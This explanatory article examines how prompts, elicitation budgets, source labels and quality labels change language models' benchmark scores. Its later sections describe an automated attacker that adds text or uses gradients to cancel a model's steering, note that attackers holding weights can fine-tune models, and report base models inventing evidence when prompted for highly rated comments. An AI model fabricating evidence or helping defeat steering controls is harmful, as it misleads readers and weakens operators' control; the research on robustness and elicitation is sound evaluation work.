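# How prompts change the measured capabilities of language models

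## What a test score owes to the model and what it owes to the prompt

A language model is a computer program that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text. Chatbots and coding agents are products built on language models. Companies, academics and governments test what the models can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for grading the answers. The public usually sees the result as a single score for a model, such as 77% on a set of science questions. But someone has usually written instructions to go with the questions, chosen whether to include solved examples and decided what form the answers should take. Different choices can produce a different score from the same model.

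### From a prompt to a score

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a token that marks the end. The temperature setting controls how the software picks. At zero it always takes the most likely token, and higher values give unlikely tokens more of a chance. A prompt changes which continuations are probable because it is part of the text the model continues. It has no lasting effect on the model, because the weights, the numbers adjusted in training, stay the same throughout.

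Training determines what the model treats as probable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes pre-training as a process in which developers expose a model to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months to produce a base model. A base model only predicts the next piece of text. Given an exam question, it may write the answer, or it may write another exam question, because many web pages list one question after another. In post-training, developers train the base model further on selected examples and reward outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check, such as a correct answer to a maths problem. The resulting model follows instructions and replies as an assistant, and many recent ones write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Nearly all the models the public uses are post-trained.

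Researchers also test base models, mostly against each other. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, compares twelve base models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters on a test suite meant for base models. One of them, Granite 3.3 8B, scored 0.0 on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, but 22.6 on DS-1000, a set of data-science coding problems. A model that solves more than a fifth of the data-science problems can presumably write some short functions. The zero therefore looks more like a mismatch between the model and the test's format than an inability to code, though we can't be sure from the scores alone.

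Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, which draws on tests of models from late 2025, describes how a benchmark run produces a score. Its main example is GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. The evaluator's code inserts each question and its options into a fixed prompt template and sends the result to the model, along with settings such as temperature. A pattern-matching script looks for the chosen letter in the model's response, compares it with the answer key and records a one or a zero. The score is the average of these values.

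Epoch AI compared four popular code libraries and found that each used a different prompt template. One OpenAI template asks the model to think step by step and end with a line giving the answer letter in a set format. Another OpenAI template shows the question and options and asks only for the final letter. Each of these templates is a default prompt, the single plain prompt that a benchmark gives to every model. The default temperature is 0 in one library, 0.5 in two and 1.0 in the fourth.

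The choice of prompt may no longer matter much on this benchmark. Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, with reasoning effort set to high, under several combinations of prompt and temperature and got averages from 74% to 80%. With 198 questions, a score of 77% has a standard error of about 3 points, so the whole spread could be due to chance, and repeat runs with identical settings varied about as much. Epoch AI thinks the prompt now has a small effect when reasoning models answer simple multiple-choice questions, but that the effect used to be larger and still is for agents. An agent gets its prompt as part of a scaffold, the program that gives a model tools, memory and repeated turns. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming repairs, changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%.

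Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, write the calculation down as a formula. With slightly different symbols, the score of model M under prompt P is

S(M, P) = (1/n) × Σ J(yᵢ, M(P(xᵢ)))

The prompt template P wraps question xᵢ, the model M produces a response, and the grading rule J grades that response by comparing it with the correct answer yᵢ. The score is the average of the n grades. P stands for everything the evaluator puts around the question, including any system message (standing instructions that come before the user's text) and any solved examples. The formula treats temperature, tools and the rest of the set-up as fixed.

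It is tempting to treat S(M, P) as a slightly noisy reading of something inside M. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, point out that this borrows an assumption from the testing of people. Classical test theory says that an observed score is a true score plus a random error that averages out to zero, so that enough questions will cancel the error. Jo and Wilson argue that language models break the assumption, because changes of phrasing, settings and context push their results in systematic directions. They write the observed result on question i as

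φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

where θᵢ is the model's underlying ability on that question, s is a shift due to how the question is phrased, r a shift due to settings such as temperature, g a shift due to context such as the system prompt, and εᵢ the random part. Only the random part is sure to shrink as the test gets longer. If a clumsy system prompt costs a model five points across the board, a test of ten thousand questions will give a result that is five points too low and has a very small error bar.

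Whether a score is too low depends on what it is compared with. Jo and Wilson assume that the shifts from phrasing cancel out over all the natural ways of putting a question, so they take a model's ability to be its average performance across those phrasings. Benchmarks usually contain only one phrasing of each question, so a single run can miss that average. Evaluators who worry about what a model could do if somebody worked at it want the best result instead of the average.

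### The elicited score and the elicitation gap

Elicitation is the work of bringing out the best performance a model can give on a task. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists some of the ways: prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts, access to a command line or the internet, several candidate answers with a choice of the best, a scaffold, or several copies of the model that criticize one another. Further training can do it too. If prompts are the only thing that varies, the elicited score is

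E(M) = the maximum of S(M, P) over every prompt P in a stated set, within a stated budget

and the elicitation gap is E(M) − S(M, P₀), where P₀ is the default prompt.

An elicited score depends on the stated set of prompts and the stated budget, which might be a number of prompts, a number of staff hours or a sum of money. If scores are exact, a wider search can raise the maximum but never lower it. Nobody can try every possible prompt, so an elicited score is a lower bound on what the model can do, and a better prompt may raise it. Real scores are noisy, however, and picking the best prompt on the same questions that produce the final score rewards lucky prompts. Careful evaluators therefore tune on one set of questions and score on another. A tuned prompt can then score below the default, as Sadjoli and colleagues found with some models and tasks.

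Usage varies a little. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, says that elicitation need not aim for the upper bound, only for a level that fits what the test is meant to measure. The network represents government evaluators from ten members, including the United States, the European Union and Japan. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) uses "elicitation gap" in much the same sense as above and concludes that a claim about a model's capability, without the conditions of the test, is a claim about one test configuration. It also reports that 21.2% of full-text papers on reasoning models disclosed whether the reasoning mode was on or off.

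An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an evaluator runs two models, Alder and Birch, on the same test with three different prompts, and the test is long enough that luck doesn't affect the scores.

| Prompt (all scores invented) | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompt: the question with a one-line instruction | 71% | 64% |
| Few-shot prompt: five solved examples, then the question | 73% | 80% |
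| Reasoning prompt: an instruction to write out the steps first | 78% | 75% |

Alder leads by 7 points under the default prompt and by 3 under the reasoning prompt, which calls for written steps, but trails by 7 when the prompt contains solved examples. Over all three prompts, Birch has the higher elicited score, 80% to Alder's 78%, and the larger elicitation gap, 16 points to Alder's 7. If the budget had covered only the default and reasoning prompts, Alder would have won by 78% to 75%. If she averages over the three prompts, in the spirit of Jo and Wilson, Alder also wins, by 74% to 73%.

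Sadjoli and colleagues tested five unnamed models from 2024, first with one shared prompt and then with instructions that a program had tuned for each model separately. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, the top scorer changed from a closed commercial model to an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. On MMLU, which covers academic subjects from law to chemistry, it changed from one closed model to another. They did not repeat the tuning to see how much its results vary, so some of the changes in ranking may be noise. They also did not test any reasoning models.

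### Four things that people call capability

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition from Harding and Sharadin, under which a system has a capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Capability in this sense is closer to the elicited score than to the default one, although it is unclear what counts as trying for a base model that continues an exam sheet with more questions. Cognitive scientists make a related distinction between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because she did not understand the wording of the question. Similarly, a base model may be unable to reply in the required format but still assign a higher probability to the correct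 completion than to the wrong one.

Some technical papers use "capability" in another sense. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) uses "accuracy" for a model's chance of solving a question in one attempt and "capability" for whether a correct answer is among the responses it can generate. If the chance in one attempt is p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will solve it at least once in 64 attempts about 96% of the time. Whether that counts as being able to solve the problem depends a good deal on whether anyone can tell which of the 64 answers is right.

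When people base decisions on a model's test scores, it helps to distinguish its performance under the default prompt, in ordinary use, with skilled prompting, and after further training.

Evaluators mostly use performance under the default prompt, S(M, P₀), to compare models. Epoch AI runs its own benchmarks with consistent, documented settings across models for this purpose. The method requires few resources, others can repeat it, and it keeps evaluators from adjusting the set-up for each model until the score rises. But the same prompt may not suit every model equally well. The International Network therefore recommends that evaluators always grade every model's answers in the same way, but decide how strictly to standardize the prompts based on what they want to learn.

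Somebody choosing a product needs to know how well the model does with the prompts real users will type, inside the product they will use. This performance can be well below the benchmark score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence up to late 2025, describes an "evaluation gap" between impressive test results and weaker performance in practice, which arises partly because tests leave out much of the mess of real tasks. A company buying a customer-service model should therefore test it on something that resembles customers' questions. If the company also has engineers who will tune the prompt for whichever model it picks, it should tune a prompt for each candidate before comparing them, as Sadjoli and colleagues recommend, because a comparison under one shared prompt doesn't measure how well each model performs with a prompt tuned for it.

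Further training changes a model's weights and so, strictly speaking, produces a new model, whereas skilled prompting leaves the weights alone. The two can bring out different behavior. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), which uses "elicitation" to mean getting information out of users, gives a recent example. By default, the post-trained model Qwen3.5-27B asked a clarifying question in response to 1.6% of requests whose intent was vague. Adding a prompt that encouraged questions raised this to 38.4%, so the model already had the ability. But with the same kind of prompt, it also asked questions in response to 42.8% of requests that were already complete. Further training got the model to ask when requests were vague without this over-asking.

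Judging how dangerous a model is requires skilled prompting and often further training. If a model could help someone attack a computer network, its score under a plain default prompt is a poor guide to what a determined attacker would get out of it. Which of the two quantities matters more depends on access. People who can reach a model only through a company's website are mostly limited to prompts and tools, while anyone who has the weights, whether published by the developer or stolen, can train the model further. The AI Security Institute notes that attackers also differ in skill, subject knowledge and computing power. The budget in the definition of the elicited score should therefore be one that the attacker in question could plausibly have.

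## Source labels: how metadata conditioning works and how much it adds

A source label is a short text placed before a document to give information about it, such as its web address or a quality rating. Researchers call using these labels in training, in the prompt or in both metadata conditioning. Several teams have trained pairs of models that differ only in whether the training text had labels, so the effect of a label in the prompt can be separated from the effect of training with labels.

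### Averaging over kinds of document

A base model trains on a mixture of encyclopedia articles, forum threads, textbooks, advertisements and much else. When it gets a question, it usually has no direct information about what kind of document it is continuing, so its best prediction is an average over the possibilities. If f stands for the kind of document, the rules of probability give

p(next | context) = Σ_f p(next | context, f) × p(f | context)

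The first factor is the probability of the next token if the document is of kind f. The second is the weight on that kind, given the text so far. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the formula with a training set made of Wikipedia and Reddit. A few Reddit-like sentences in the prompt raise the weight on Reddit, and the model's predictions become more Reddit-like. The formula describes what a good predictor of mixed text has to output, but the model need not store such a sum anywhere.

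A source label adds less when the question already suggests its source. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model's answers are right 80% of the time in encyclopedia-like text and 40% of the time in forum-like text. If a question gives no hint of its source and the model gives each kind of text a weight of 0.5, it is right 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60% of the time. A label that raises the weight on encyclopedia-like text to 0.95 increases this to 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 40% = 78%. If the question already reads like an encyclopedia entry, so that the weight starts at 0.9, the model is right 76% of the time without a label, and raising the weight to 0.95 adds only 2 points.

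The gain is the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of text, multiplied by the change in weight. That is 18 points (40 × 0.45) if the question gives no hint and 2 points (40 × 0.05) if it reads like an encyclopedia. No label can raise this model's accuracy above 80%, because shifting the weights doesn't change its accuracy within encyclopedia-like text. A label also has no effect unless the model has learned to connect it with a kind of document, and it may not have learned this, because developers usually discard addresses and ratings before training. Asking for highly rated or expert answers may also fail with models that never trained on such labels.

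The percentages in the example assume that the software samples each answer according to its probability. Many multiple-choice tests instead take the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. On those tests, a label affects the score only when it changes which option is most probable, so a large shift in probabilities may change the score very little.

### Control codes, preference labels and MeCo

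Developers of translation systems were already adding labels to training data in the 2010s, to mark the target language or the level of politeness. In 2019 Keskar and colleagues presented CTRL, a language model whose training documents began with "control codes" based on features such as the web domain or section of Reddit a text came from. Users could then choose a code to get matching text. Korbak and colleagues (2023) marked segments of the training text as good or bad according to a measure of human preferences, then asked the model for good text at test time. The model produced undesirable text less often, including in response to prompts written to provoke it, and kept its performance on ordinary tasks. Both projects used labels mainly to control what a model writes.

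Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, asked whether labels also improve a model's test scores. In their method, MeCo, each document in the first 90% of training follows a line with the domain name of its source website. The model learns to predict only the document, not the domain name. For the last 10%, which they call the cooldown, the model trains on documents without domain names so that it also works without them.

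The main MeCo experiment used models with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on 160 billion tokens of filtered web text. On ten multiple-choice tasks, with five solved examples and no web address in each prompt, the ordinary model averaged 55.7 and the MeCo model 56.7. An ordinary model trained on 240 billion tokens, 50% more, also reached 56.7. Selecting better documents with a classifier gave only 56.0, though the web text had already been filtered once with that classifier.

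Results varied by task. Scores rose from 46.0 to 51.2 on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and from 35.2 to 38.5 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, but fell by 0.9 to 1.6 points on three of the ten tasks. The average score rose at every other model size tested, by 0.2 points at 600 million parameters and by 0.6 at both 3 billion and 8 billion. It also rose by 1.1 and 0.8 points for models trained on two other collections of web text.

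Gao and colleagues trained each model once, so a one-point difference could be noise. To estimate the noise, they repeated the last tenth of the ordinary run with different data, and the average varied by about 0.1 points. Full runs probably vary more, because the three versions shared the first nine tenths of their training. The choice of questions adds more noise. An average over ten tasks of about 1,000 questions each has a standard error of roughly half a point, though part of that cancels when two models answer the same questions. The consistent direction of the differences across model sizes and datasets is better evidence than any single comparison.

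The cooldown was essential. A model trained without it, with an address before every document, came to depend on the addresses and scored 50.3 when the test prompts had none, 5.4 points below the ordinary model.

### What an address in the prompt adds

In one MeCo test, the weights stay fixed and only the prompt changes. The team invented a plausible web address for each task, such as a fact-quiz site for OpenBookQA and a social-skills site for questions about social situations, and put it before the prompts of both models. They didn't try alternative addresses, which avoided tuning on the test questions.

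| Average over ten tasks, five solved examples | No address | Invented address |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| MeCo model | 56.7 | 57.2 |

Adding addresses to the prompt raised the ordinary model's score by 0.1 points and the MeCo model's by 0.5. Training with labels accounts for 1.0 of the 1.5 points between the lowest and highest scores, and the label in the prompt accounts for the other 0.5. This suggests that a label helps only if the model has learned what labels mean.

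The scores on individual tasks make this less clear. With the invented addresses, TruthfulQA rose by 1.9 points for the ordinary model and 1.6 for the MeCo model. CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, rose by 1.3 and 1.4. ARC-Easy, which contains school science questions, fell by 1.3 and 1.5. On these tasks, then, the ordinary model responded to the addresses about as much as the MeCo model did. The 0.4-point difference between the average gains is small compared with these changes, and it comes from only one pair of models.

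Effects were larger when the prompts contained no solved examples. In this setting, Gao and colleagues tested the MeCo model with two real websites, 4chan's message boards, which are known for offensive posts, and the trivia site Fact Monster.

| Address before the question (MeCo model, no solved examples) | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
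| 4chan | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
| Fact Monster | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |

The choice between the two websites changes the CommonsenseQA score by 7.3 points. An address added more without solved examples than with five of them on all three benchmarks: 6.2 points versus 1.4 on CommonsenseQA, 4.0 versus 0.4 on OpenBookQA, and 2.5 versus 0.5 on ARC-Challenge. The comparison is loose because the addresses differed between the two tests. The mixture formula suggests a reason for the difference. A bare question gives the model little evidence about what it is continuing, while five solved quiz questions make that fairly clear. On CommonsenseQA, solved examples also helped more than the address, raising the MeCo model's score from 54.7 to 63.8.

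The ordinary model has no zero-shot scores (scores without solved examples) with these addresses, so a model that never trained on labels might also gain some of the 6.2 points.

Addresses also changed the tone of the text. The team sampled 4,096 passages from each model, with either an empty prompt or only the address of English Wikipedia, and scored them with an automatic classifier of toxic comments. The address lowered the toxicity of both models, and with it the MeCo model scored well below the ordinary model. The ordinary model had evidently learned some connection between Wikipedia's address and Wikipedia's tone from addresses scattered through its training text. Its tone changed more readily than its average test score, as one would expect if encyclopedic and casual text differ more in politeness than in how often they contain correct answers to quiz questions.

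In another experiment, Gao and colleagues replaced every address in training with a random string, always using the same string for the same website. The model, tested without labels, again scored 56.7. So the benefit in training does not depend on the meaning of the address, and seems to come from the information that certain documents belong together. Short topic descriptions written by another model did nearly as well, at 56.6, while using only the ending of the address, such as "org", helped less. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to give more weight to useful groups of documents, or may organize what it learns better, but they do not claim to know which.

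A model whose training labels were all random strings could not link an invented fact-quiz address to the content expected of such a site. The scrambled labels therefore explain the 1.0 points gained from training, but not the further gain from a well-chosen address in the prompt.

### Why training with labels can make a model worse

In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) looked for the limits of the method using an artificial language they built. Each sentence starts as one symbol and grows over five levels, as rules replace each symbol with two or three others. Each level has two alternative sets of rules, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars. The label shows which set applies at each level. Half of the training sentences carried labels for the first 0, 1, 3 or 5 levels, and the other half carried blanks.

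At test time, the team left the metadata blank for all models. They gave each model the beginning of a sentence, let it write the rest, and checked whether the result was grammatical.

| Levels labelled in training | 1-token prompt | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| 1 | 20.0% | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
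| 3 | 0.0% | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

With a prompt of five tokens, the model trained without labels completed 81% of sentences correctly, and the model trained with full labels completed none. With 25 tokens, the fully labelled model caught up, and the models with one or three labelled levels scored 6 to 7 points higher. Full labels gave no clear advantage at any prompt length. The 20% in the first column has a spread of 40 points, so it means little.

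The explanation uses the same formula as before, with the label j in place of the source:

p(completion | prompt) = Σ_j p(completion | prompt, j) × p(j | prompt)

A model that often sees the label in training is trained well on the first factor, completing a sentence when the rules are known, but less on the second, working out the rules from the sentence. If the test prompt has no label, the model needs both. It benefits from its training on the first factor when the prompt is long enough to make the rules easy to infer, but fails when the prompt is short. To check this explanation, Higuchi and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the label from the models' internal activity. After five tokens, the classifiers did no better than chance on the models with three or five labelled levels, but succeeded more often on the model without labels. By 50 to 100 tokens, the gap had mostly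 closed.

The account of why short prompts fail is plausible but probably incomplete. Without labels in the prompt, all four models predicted the next token almost equally well, even at the sixth position in the sentence. It is odd that a difference too small to see in next-token prediction should reduce 81% to zero when the models write whole sentences.

The pattern partly carries over to real text. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. They put labels before 90% of the text and mixed the unlabelled 10% in throughout. They tested the models on nine tasks, with no labels in the prompts, and averaged the scores.

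| Label in training | No solved examples | Five solved examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 46.9 | 47.8 |
| Quality score | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Topic and format | 46.3 | 46.7 |
| Web address and quality score | 45.8 | 46.1 |
| MeCo recipe | 46.2 | 46.7 |

Training with web addresses added 1.1 points when the prompt contained five solved examples and only 0.2 when it contained none. With five examples, the model trained with addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match the ordinary model, trained without them, at 100 billion. Adding quality scores to the addresses left the model slightly below the ordinary one. The researchers suspect that the groups a model infers from addresses conflict with the groups the scores impose.

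This result is compatible with the large zero-shot gains in the MeCo work because the two experiments compare different things. The 6.2-point gain on CommonsenseQA comes from adding an address to a label-trained model's prompt, while the 0.2-point difference is between a label-trained model and an ordinary one when neither gets an address. A bare question gives a label-trained model little information about the source, so its training helps little until the prompt includes an address.

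The two studies also found the same gain from putting an address before prompts that include solved examples. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, hand-picked addresses raised the address model's score from 47.8 to 48.3, and Gao and colleagues also found a half-point gain. Fitting labels raised the topic model's score from 46.7 to 47.5 and the quality model's from 46.6 to 47.0.

The two groups disagree about the MeCo recipe itself, which scored 46.7 with five examples in the replication, the same as ordinary training. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi mention differences in data, models and testing software as possible reasons. Both groups found that including web addresses in training raises scores by about a point, but only one found that it helps to finish training on plain documents.

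*URLs Help, Topics Guide* also contains a vivid demonstration that a label can pull a model away from the truth. The method exaggerates a label's influence. For every candidate token, the software takes the model's raw score without the label, s₀, and with it, s₁, and uses

s = s₀ + γ(s₁ − s₀)

Setting γ to 0 ignores the label, 1 applies it normally, and higher values give it extra weight. With a label for health articles and γ at 1.5, GPT-4o rated the model's continuations of 50 health and medical prompts an average of 9.1 out of 10, against 8.0 without the label. The ordinary model scored about 7.7 under the same treatment. But with a label for personal blogs about fashion and γ at 2, the model wrote that Julius Caesar was assassinated because "of his taste in makeup". Extra weight on a label improves accuracy only if documents of that kind tend to be accurate on the subject.

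### Which labels help

The quality scores did poorly partly because they were whole numbers, and only three values were left after filtering. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with the same kind of model and finer labels. The test prompts contained five solved examples and no labels. The ordinary model again averaged 46.7. Three-level quality scores gave 46.6, but scores on a scale with about 25 steps gave 47.3. Topic and format labels from a fixed list gave 46.7, while free-form descriptions of topic and format written by another model gave 47.3. Full URLs still gave the highest average, 47.7.

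When parts of the full web address were tested separately, the domain name gave 47.2, and the path after it, which often names the page's topic, gave 46.9. The opening "https", which is the same for nearly every page, gave 46.6. By the end of training, two good labels together were no better than one. Combining addresses with fine-grained quality scores sped up the early stages, but the lead then faded.

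Labels can also help when they come after the text and the model has to predict them. With this placement, the team got 47.1 from three-level quality scores and 47.3 from free topic descriptions. The gain cannot come from a shift in the weights on different sources, because the label comes too late to affect the model's predictions of the text. Perhaps predicting the labels trains the model to track quality and topic as it processes the text.

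Part of the apparent benefit of metadata may not come from the information it contains. Fan and colleagues trained a model with the same five meaningless tokens before documents. It scored 47.1, achieving about 40% of the gain from full addresses. The model's internal activity also differed with document quality, even though the labels were identical.

All these gains are around a point or less, in small models. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), a team mostly at Nvidia, report much larger ones. They had a separate language model grade documents on style, expertise, educational value, accuracy and efficiency, then placed one of five labels, from low to high, before each document. In one experiment they trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters from scratch and labelled only the maths and code, about 15% of the data. Its zero-shot average on eight benchmarks was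 48.7, against 43.1 for ordinary training. Its score on school maths problems (GSM8K) was 50.2, against 35.8. Reading comprehension scores were nearly the same, and the score on a set of hard science questions was 2 points lower than with ordinary training.

An existing model that was trained further on labelled maths and code did about as well as one given ordinary training when the prompt had no label, and much better when it had one. Testing it with a plain default prompt would have missed nearly all of the improvement.

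Cui and colleagues also let the ordinary model use the same set of labels, so the gain doesn't simply come from having more prompts to choose from. In a run that continued training on a broad mix of data, the ordinary model averaged 46.8 with the short labels available and 49.6 with written descriptions of high-quality output available instead. The corresponding models trained with labels and with written critiques reached 53.1 and 55.7, respectively. A written description may thus help a model that has never trained on one, though some of the 2.8-point difference could be luck in choosing among several prefixes.

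No experiment has settled why quality labels had a much larger effect here than in the work on web pages, but there is a possible explanation based on the mixture formula. Collections of maths and code contain correct and incorrect solutions to similar problems, so the "high" and "low" groups may differ widely in accuracy, and it is hard to predict from the statement of a problem how good the solution will be. Both conditions make a label valuable. In the educational web pages, by contrast, a filter had already removed the documents with low scores.

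The advantage persisted in longer training but became less consistent. The team took a 12-billion-parameter model already trained on 18 trillion tokens and trained it further on code. Labels raised its score on HumanEval by 10.3 points but lowered its score on MBPP, another set of short Python exercises, by 4.7. During post-training on sample conversations, labels raised the average scores by only 0.8 to 1.7 points. Cui and colleagues think this is because developers pick such conversations carefully, so there is less variation in quality for labels to mark.

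Some developers now use labels in full-scale training. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open model that uses 11 billion of its parameters for each token, describes starting every training example with a string that gives the text's type, language, domain and source. The model learned to predict both the string and the text at first, and later only the text. Developers can leave such labels out of a product's documentation, so outside evaluators may not know which strings a model has learned to respond to.

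### Labels that the model fills in itself

Users rarely know which labels a model was trained with, so in *Treasure Hunt*, D'souza, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025) trained a model to supply its own. They fine-tuned a Cohere base model with 7 billion parameters on 2.7 million examples of instructions and answers. Up to 90 markers described properties such as quality, length, language, subject and task. The team put the markers in the prompt, often removing some or all of them, and again at the start of the answer, where it always kept them. At test time the model therefore writes a list of markers before it answers, and a user can set any of them in advance.

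GPT-4o judged the answers against those of Google's Gemma 2 9B on a set of hard user requests. A model fine-tuned on the same data without markers won 32.1% of the time, and the model with markers won 37.8%, even though the prompts contained no markers. On subjects that made up less than 5% of the training data, the gain was 9.1 points. This fits the mixture formula, because a rare kind of document starts with a low weight, which naming it can raise by more. The markers the model writes before its answer may also serve as a brief plan, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

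Explicit markers gave closer control. When users asked for answers below a certain length, the model without markers exceeded the limit 36.6% of the time. With a length marker in place of the written instruction, the rate was 1.3%. Changing only the quality markers raised the win rate against the model without markers from 48.2% to 56.5%. However, the judge was the same reward model (a program that scores answers) that had assigned the quality markers in training. The gain therefore shows that the model learned to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, which may not be the answers people would prefer.

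Removing all markers from some training prompts made a large difference. When every training prompt had at least some markers, the model named the right subject for only 3.3% of test requests, compared with 74.9% when half of the prompts had none. Higuchi and colleagues saw the same failure in their artificial language, in models that were often given the label and so got too little practice inferring it. But they had also left half of their sentences unlabelled, so the share of unlabelled text can't be the only factor.

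### A separate channel for labels

An ordinary label is part of the prompt text, and later text can outweigh it. In the formula, the weight p(f | context) depends on all the text so far, so a page of forum-like writing after an encyclopedia's address can shift weight back towards the forum. Anyone else who controls part of the text also has some control over these weights.

Castillo and colleagues therefore moved the labels out of the text. Their model, Mancelle-3B, has one part that reads the labels and another that produces the text. The second part can use the labels at every step, but nothing it reads or writes can change them. Because the label is fixed from outside, the model predicts from p(next | context, f), without the uncertain weight p(f | context).

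The labels come from the internal activity of an existing Gemma model. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks that activity down into recognizable features, identified thousands of properties of text, and the team condensed them into 844 labels. Each training passage carried labels for properties it had and for some it lacked. The team also spliced unrelated passages together, which made the preceding text less useful for predicting what came next and increased the benefit of using the labels. If the user sets no labels, the model predicts its own for each new passage.

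To test the control, the team steered several models towards 50 concepts and let an automated attacker add text to the requests to cancel the steering. Mancelle-3B kept 92% of its concept score, a judge's rating of how strongly the intended concept came through. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and SmolLM3-3B, two instruction-following models of similar size that were steered with an ordinary prompt, kept 26% and 19%.

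Those two models are not the fairest comparison, since they had no special training in following such requests. A 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model that the team fine-tuned on steered conversations kept 85% with instructions in ordinary text, not far behind Mancelle-3B. The separate channel helped more under stronger attacks. When the attacker could use the model's internal gradients to optimize the added input, Mancelle-3B still kept 81%, while the fine-tuned Pythia model kept 33% to 42%. A smaller pair of models with the same data and training recipe differed in the same direction.

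An attack that directly changes the model's internal activity still weakens the labels about as much as it weakens other forms of steering. Labels that the model predicts for itself depend on the text, so an attacker might be able to influence those.

The separate channel also did not make the model more capable. Mancelle-3B scored 35.0% on MMLU's academic questions and 14.0% on HumanEval, while a Pythia model fine-tuned without the steered conversations scored 38.6% and 15.2%. Castillo and colleagues attribute the difference to training data that they repeated nearly ten times.

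## Asking for quality: high ratings, named authors and expert roles

Users can also ask for quality in ordinary words, by putting a high rating or a respected author's name above the text they want, or by telling the model that it is an expert. Model developers recommend giving the model a role. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a technical report from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, quotes Google's advice to "assign a role" and sample prompts from Anthropic and OpenAI that cast the model as an expert tax analyst or a world-class Python developer.

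In the training data, careful answers often appear near a professor's name, a journal's title or a high vote count, so adding such a label to a prompt might raise the weight on the better kind of document, as in the mixture formula. But this makes answers more correct only if the model has seen the label in training, the label goes with correctness and not just with popularity or polish, and the model can write answers of the quality the label indicates.

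Some labels of quality are more common in training text than others. The names of famous authors appear all over the web beside their work, but a physics textbook rarely says that its author is a world-class physicist, so "you are an expert" has no obvious counterpart in the text that a base model learns from. Post-trained models learn to follow role instructions, but they also learn to answer carefully without being asked. If post-training has already put most of the probability on expert-like text, asking for expertise can change little.

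### High ratings and invented evidence

Ratings are a good test of whether a label correlates with correctness. In *Virtual Comments*, the essayist Gwern proposes a model that would comment on unpublished drafts in the manner of the regulars on LessWrong, a forum whose readers vote comments up or down. Authors could then deal with predictable objections before posting. Because chatbots tend to give obvious or flattering feedback, Gwern suggests training the model on the forum's posts and comments together with their vote scores, called karma, and then prompting it for high-karma comments.

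Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, showed Gwern some base model outputs prompted in this way. Highly rated comments on the forum often cite personal experience or published evidence, so the model wrote comments that cited made-up evidence. Gwern gives the example of a simulated Gwern replying to a post that suggests trying some new technique x with, "I've tried x over 100× and it never worked!" Such a comment would deserve its votes if it were real, but the model hasn't tried x, and nobody else has either if x is new.

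A hypothetical example shows how a high-rating label can lead a model to invent evidence. Suppose that 5% of a forum's comments report a personal test, and that 60% of those get a high rating, compared with 10% of the rest. Highly rated comments that report a test then make up 0.05 × 60% = 3% of all comments, and highly rated comments that don't make up 0.95 × 10% = 9.5%. So 3 / 12.5 = 24% of highly rated comments report a test. A model that has learned these proportions will report a test in 5% of its comments without the label and in 24% with it. Most of the people who reported tests had run them, but the model has run none. A model that has learned more accurately what earns a high rating will therefore invent more evidence.

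The label fails because conditioning on an outcome is different from causing it. On the forum, somebody runs a test, writes about it and gets votes. A reader who sees the votes can reason backwards and conclude that a test was more likely than usual. Typing a high rating into a prompt changes which comment the model writes, but it can't make a test have happened. If T means that a test took place and R means a high rating, then

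p(T | R) > p(T), but p(T | do(R)) = p(T)

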